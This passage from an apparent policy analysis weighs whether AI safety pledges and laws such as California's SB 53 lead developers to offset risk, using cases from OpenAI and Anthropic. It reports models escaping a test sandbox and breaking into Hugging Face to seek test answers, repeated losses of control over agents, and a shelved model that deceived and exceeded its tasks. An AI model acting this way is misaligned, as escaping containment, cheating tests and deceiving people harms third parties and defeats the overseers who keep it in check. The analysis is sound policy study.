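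Audits address the objection about verification better than the objection about weak promises. If a company promises six weeks of testing and completes six, an auditor in Illinois must report that it complied, even if the model needed twelve. The company could then advertise a clean audit, which customers might mistake for proof that the model was safe. SB 53 at least gives developers no such official approval to advertise.

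## The record of AI developers under pledges and under law

AI developers publish their safety policies and any revisions, so anyone can follow how their promises have changed. Outsiders have a much harder time seeing what developers do internally, or what they would have done without the promises. The record begins in 2023 with pledges alone. Since August 2025, the largest developers have been subject to both pledges and laws.

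### The White House and Seoul pledges

The White House commitments of July 2023 covered eight subjects, including internal and external testing, labelling AI-generated content, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Taken literally, this would let a company drop a pledge as soon as a law covered its subject, even if the law required less. The weaker law would then have crowded out the pledge.

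*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the commitments by then, using only what each had made public. On average, the companies earned a little over half of the possible points, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. They did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. A zero could mean that a company had poor security or only that it had not disclosed its security measures, which companies have good reasons to keep private. The study did not examine whether companies took more risk because of the safeguards they adopted.

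In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they chose themselves. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near a red line. All four companies or their parents had signed the Seoul commitments.

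### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, dates from December 2023 and allowed the release only of models with a risk of "medium" or lower. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025 and allows the release of a model with "High" capability once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The first version already scored a model's risk with its safeguards in place, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

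The second version also covers what happens if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would adjust its requirements only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly admitted the adjustment, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

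In this clause, OpenAI reserved the right to take more risk when someone else's safeguards were poor. That is not offsetting, which would mean taking more risk because its own safeguards had improved. The clause predates the EU duties of August 2025 and Governor Newsom's signing of SB 53 that September. Companies were loosening their promises before any law made those promises enforceable, so later loosening does not by itself show that the law caused it.

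### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

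An appendix still contains a promise to delay. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. This promise somewhat resembles the pledges in Han and colleagues' model, which take effect only if both sides agree, but nobody penalises Anthropic if it breaks the promise.

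Anthropic's new approach lets it justify going ahead partly by comparing its models with its rivals'. If five developers each added 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, each could truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the total would be 10 points. Anthropic tries to limit this problem by promising to acknowledge when risks are high in absolute terms. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

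Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The disagreement depends partly on how rivals would react to one company's restraint. In Gan's model, that restraint can slow rivals down or speed them up.

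Anthropic's explanation fits the channel in which a company that adopts a burdensome safeguard alone falls behind, and Anthropic writes that regulating all the relevant developers would probably work best. The explanation doesn't mention feeling safer, so this is not offsetting either.

### A safeguard that made a release possible

Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations that used it for defence. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June 2026. A week later, Anthropic launched two models of the same class: Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 for broader use, with extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, these safeguards passed some requests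 to a weaker model.

This is the clearest case of offsetting in the record. On the same day, Anthropic released the model with extra safeguards to the public and limited the related model to vetted partners. It evidently accepted much wider exposure because of the safeguards.

The case does not show how much of the protection Anthropic offset. Suppose vetted partners make 10 harmful requests a month and the model helps with all of them, while the general public would make 1,000.

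| Share of the public's harmful requests that safeguards stop | Requests that succeed | Result compared with vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 percent | 1 | Partial offset, so people are safer |
| 99 percent | 10 | Complete offset |
| 95 percent | 50 | More than complete offset |

In this example, a safeguard that stops 95 percent of misuse permits a release that would still increase harm fivefold. The comparison leaves out the stronger model's benefits to everyone else, including people who use it to defend their own systems.

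Three days after the public launch, Anthropic announced that the US government had intervened on national-security grounds. According to Faegre Drinker, the company suspended access. Later versions of Fable have become publicly available. Unlike SB 53, the intervention restricted exposure directly.

No law specified these safeguards, so in that sense Anthropic chose them. But the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks had formally applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not yet enforce it. Fable 5 is therefore a case of offsetting a largely voluntary safeguard, and there is no matching case in which a law forced the same safeguard on an unwilling company.

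### GPT-6 Astra and the cost of protection

OpenAI went through a similar process that summer, after its models attacked another company during a test. In August 2026 it announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had also begun rewriting the framework.

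OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release. Two days later OpenAI released the model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI had already been testing the model and building protections for weeks, so the two-day gap understates how long it spent preparing.

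Here too, better protection made a broad release acceptable to the company, so the release is consistent with offsetting. But the protection also required more computing. Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. If that applied to every training run, a fixed stock of computers could complete only about 83 percent as many runs as before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its stricter standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

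A safeguard can therefore give the developer a reason to release a more dangerous model, while also slowing work on the next one by using up resources. To find out which effect was larger, an investigator would have to know when OpenAI would have released Astra without the new safeguards, and the company itself may not have been able to say.

OpenAI then asked California to make some of its new practices compulsory. It wanted SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, to require developers to monitor models during training and testing and to meet stronger security standards. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect established companies from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. A monitoring requirement would not force OpenAI to change anything at first, because it already did this monitoring,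 but rivals that did not would have to start.

### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting its own actions.

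This is an improvement in that a safety test worked as intended. A company that offset the benefit of testing would have been reassured by having a test and launched anyway. The delay to customers was fairly short, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November.

However, the same behaviour can produce offsetting, because a developer that holds back when a model fails a test is likely to go further when one passes. Judging by GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI was showing the caution Trammell expected from developers by September 2026, at least for public release.

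It is not clear whether a pledge or a law led OpenAI to shelve the model. SB 53 lets a developer release a deceptive model if the developer is honest about it and follows its own framework. The European Commission, though, had gained the power to block market access eight weeks earlier. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after the summer's attack and had commercial reasons not to sell an unreliable assistant. On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described its own guidelines as early and the full standard as an aspiration.

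### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

If enforceable promises give developers a reason to promise less, their frameworks should have become weaker or vaguer after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose documents are the easiest to compare, are mixed.

| Subject | Before 2026 | In 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing at Anthropic | Pause if protections are inadequate | Delay mainly if the company has a clear lead | Weaker |
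| Risk reporting at Anthropic | Reports tied mostly to particular models | Added reports every three to six months, covering some internal models | Stronger |
| Safety goals at Anthropic | Required protections for each level of capability | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" | Weaker |
| Manipulation at OpenAI | Handled through terms of use and monitoring | A named risk in its legal framework, with an approach still "exploratory" | Stronger on paper |
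| Legal status at both | One main safety policy | Separate documents for legal duties | Unclear |

Anthropic has also revised its policy more often since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It issued four versions in the 28 months before that date and five more by early July. Frequent revision may mean that the company is learning or that its promises do not last long enough to constrain it, and the number of versions does not show which.

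The last row of the table may matter most for enforcement. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it calls its official framework under SB 53 and a public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements" and kept the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic makes a similar separation, calling its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addressing SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

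If OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, the state might have no case under SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks, although the ban on false statements could still apply. It is unclear why OpenAI separated the documents. It may have moved its firmer promises out of the requirement's reach on purpose, which would be evasion, or it may have had the ordinary reason that laws define catastrophic risk differently and a single policy would have to fit all of them.

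Under its legal framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model without further protection if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The framework has no exception based on rivals' actions like the one in the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable through "a holistic judgment", and it promises only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. A regulator would find it difficult to prove that the company had broken such a promise.

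There is little sign that the law crowded out voluntary safety work altogether. OpenAI (2026) continued to call its voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and Anthropic added duties to its own voluntary policy. But these are the companies' own descriptions, and neither publishes how many people or how much computing power it devotes to safety work that no law covers.

### The first alleged breach

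The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to keep a promise in its Preparedness Framework to add safeguards against the model deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI had apparently not added them.

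OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" but said it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It clarified this in the safety report it published with the model. The company concluded that the promise did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex because its tests and internal experts indicated that the model lacked such autonomy.

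The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not be sure whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI has no definitive test for this and relies on substitutes, and an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not think the original wording was ambiguous.

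If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI complied on paper while leaving out something it had promised, which is evasion. If OpenAI is right, it kept a promise it had worded badly. Either way, OpenAI did not originally draft the passage to get around SB 53, because it wrote the framework in April 2025, before the law existed. But the law may have made the ambiguity more useful to OpenAI. A company that risks only its reputation can admit an oversight and correct it, but the threat of a fine gives it more reason to defend the narrowest reading.

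The case is unresolved, and California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation came from outsiders reading public documents, and Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted that enforcement would have to begin that way. Outsiders can compare a release with a published promise, but they cannot easily repeat OpenAI's tests of autonomy.

### The Hugging Face attack

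The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to classify, because it began with a safety test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and, according to KQED, switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks so that the result would be accurate. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software libraries. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved between machines until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

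Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had written in its legal framework that it runs models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", meaning limited outward connections. If the company switched off the filters because it trusted the sandbox, it was offsetting one safeguard by removing another. It would also have overestimated the sandbox, like the overconfident lab in Trammell's model. But OpenAI might have needed to switch off the filters anyway, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. Outsiders could tell which reason applied only by seeing the company's internal discussions from before the test.

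SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, so other developers could have had similar incidents without anyone knowing. KQED notes that only OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers does not mean they had none.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the Attorney General's Office alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit's caption cites the unfair-competition law, which covers misleading the public, and the nuisance law, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53.

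The California Attorney General alleges in a complaint that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting. The Attorney General also alleges that the company missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack and broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents.

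The allegations match the prediction that legally required safeguards will move risk into places that rules on public release do not cover, but they do not show that a rule moved it. Developers tested models without filters before SB 53 took effect, and they would need to do so for accurate measurements even without a law. The state would have to show that OpenAI moved risky work inside the company because outside release had become safer or more regulated, and the opening paragraphs do not include that allegation.

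A claim based on misleading statements is easier to bring against a company that has made many specific promises, so it gives developers another reason to say less. A nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so a company can't avoid it by wording its promises carefully. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* dates the experimental model's release to July and describes 15 states that demanded transparency from the company afterwards. OpenAI thus faced legal pressure from many sources, most of them outside the new AI laws.

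OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after the suit, described separate protections for research, internal use and public release, and said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. The changes had begun in August, so the suit cannot have prompted them, though the prospect of a suit may have.

### European enforcement and the companies that did not sign

By late November, the only enforcement reported in Europe was questioning of developers, and three months of questioning is too little to show a change in their behaviour.

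Comparing companies that signed the EU Code of Practice with those that didn't also reveals little. The Future of Life Institute found weaker pause promises at four companies, three of which had signed the whole Code. The fourth, Meta, had not signed. Both companies that disclosed containment failures had signed, but so had Google and Mistral, which disclosed none. xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, also disclosed none. Because Meta is the only prominent company among them that refused to sign, any difference between the groups could be due to something specific to Meta.

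The Code seems to have widened the range of risks that one signatory, OpenAI, covers. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would rely on terms of use and monitoring to address it. Its 2026 legal framework includes harmful manipulation, one of the risks that signatories of the Code must assess. OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release may be the best way to deal with this risk, so the Code's effect on the company's written duties is clearer than its effect on practice.

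### Comparing before with after

The table classifies each case and gives the status of the safeguard or promise involved.

| Case | Chosen or required | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | Chosen | Undetermined |
| Anthropic's weaker promise to pause, 2026 | Chosen | Undetermined |
| Claude Fable 5 | Chosen, with a general EU duty in the background | Offsetting, amount unknown |
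| GPT-6 Astra | Chosen, with an enforceable EU duty in the background | Offsetting, amount unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Chosen, with an enforceable EU duty in the background | Improvement, cause unknown |
| Manipulation in OpenAI's legal framework | Required of signatories | Improvement on paper |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Chosen promise that SB 53 may have made enforceable | Undetermined, possibly evasion |
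| Hugging Face attack | Chosen sandbox | Undetermined, possibly offsetting |

Both clear cases of offsetting involve safeguards that developers chose. The record has no case in which a law forced a specific technical safeguard on a developer that had declined it, so these two cases don't show that developers offset chosen safeguards more than required ones. Offsetting under a legal requirement would also be harder to find, because companies like to announce that a safeguard made a release possible but don't announce that they took less care because a rule reassured them.

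There is also no date that allows a clean before-and-after comparison. In the seven months between SB 53 taking effect and the Commission gaining its enforcement powers, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Any change in the companies' behaviour after January could be a response to the law, to more dangerous models, to a rival's launch or to the attack. Companies also expected the laws before they took effect. OpenAI was lobbying over SB 53 in 2025, so its conduct that year doesn't show how it would behave with no law in prospect.

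Incident counts would be misleading even if every company published them. Suppose a developer's models escape their test environments 10 times in one year and its monitoring detects 4 of the escapes. The next year's models are more capable and would escape 30 times, but a new safeguard required by law prevents half of these escapes, and better monitoring detects 12 of the remaining 15. The published count triples from 4 to 12 even though the safeguard prevented 15 escapes. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control has no earlier count to compare it with, and no other developer has published a comparable figure.
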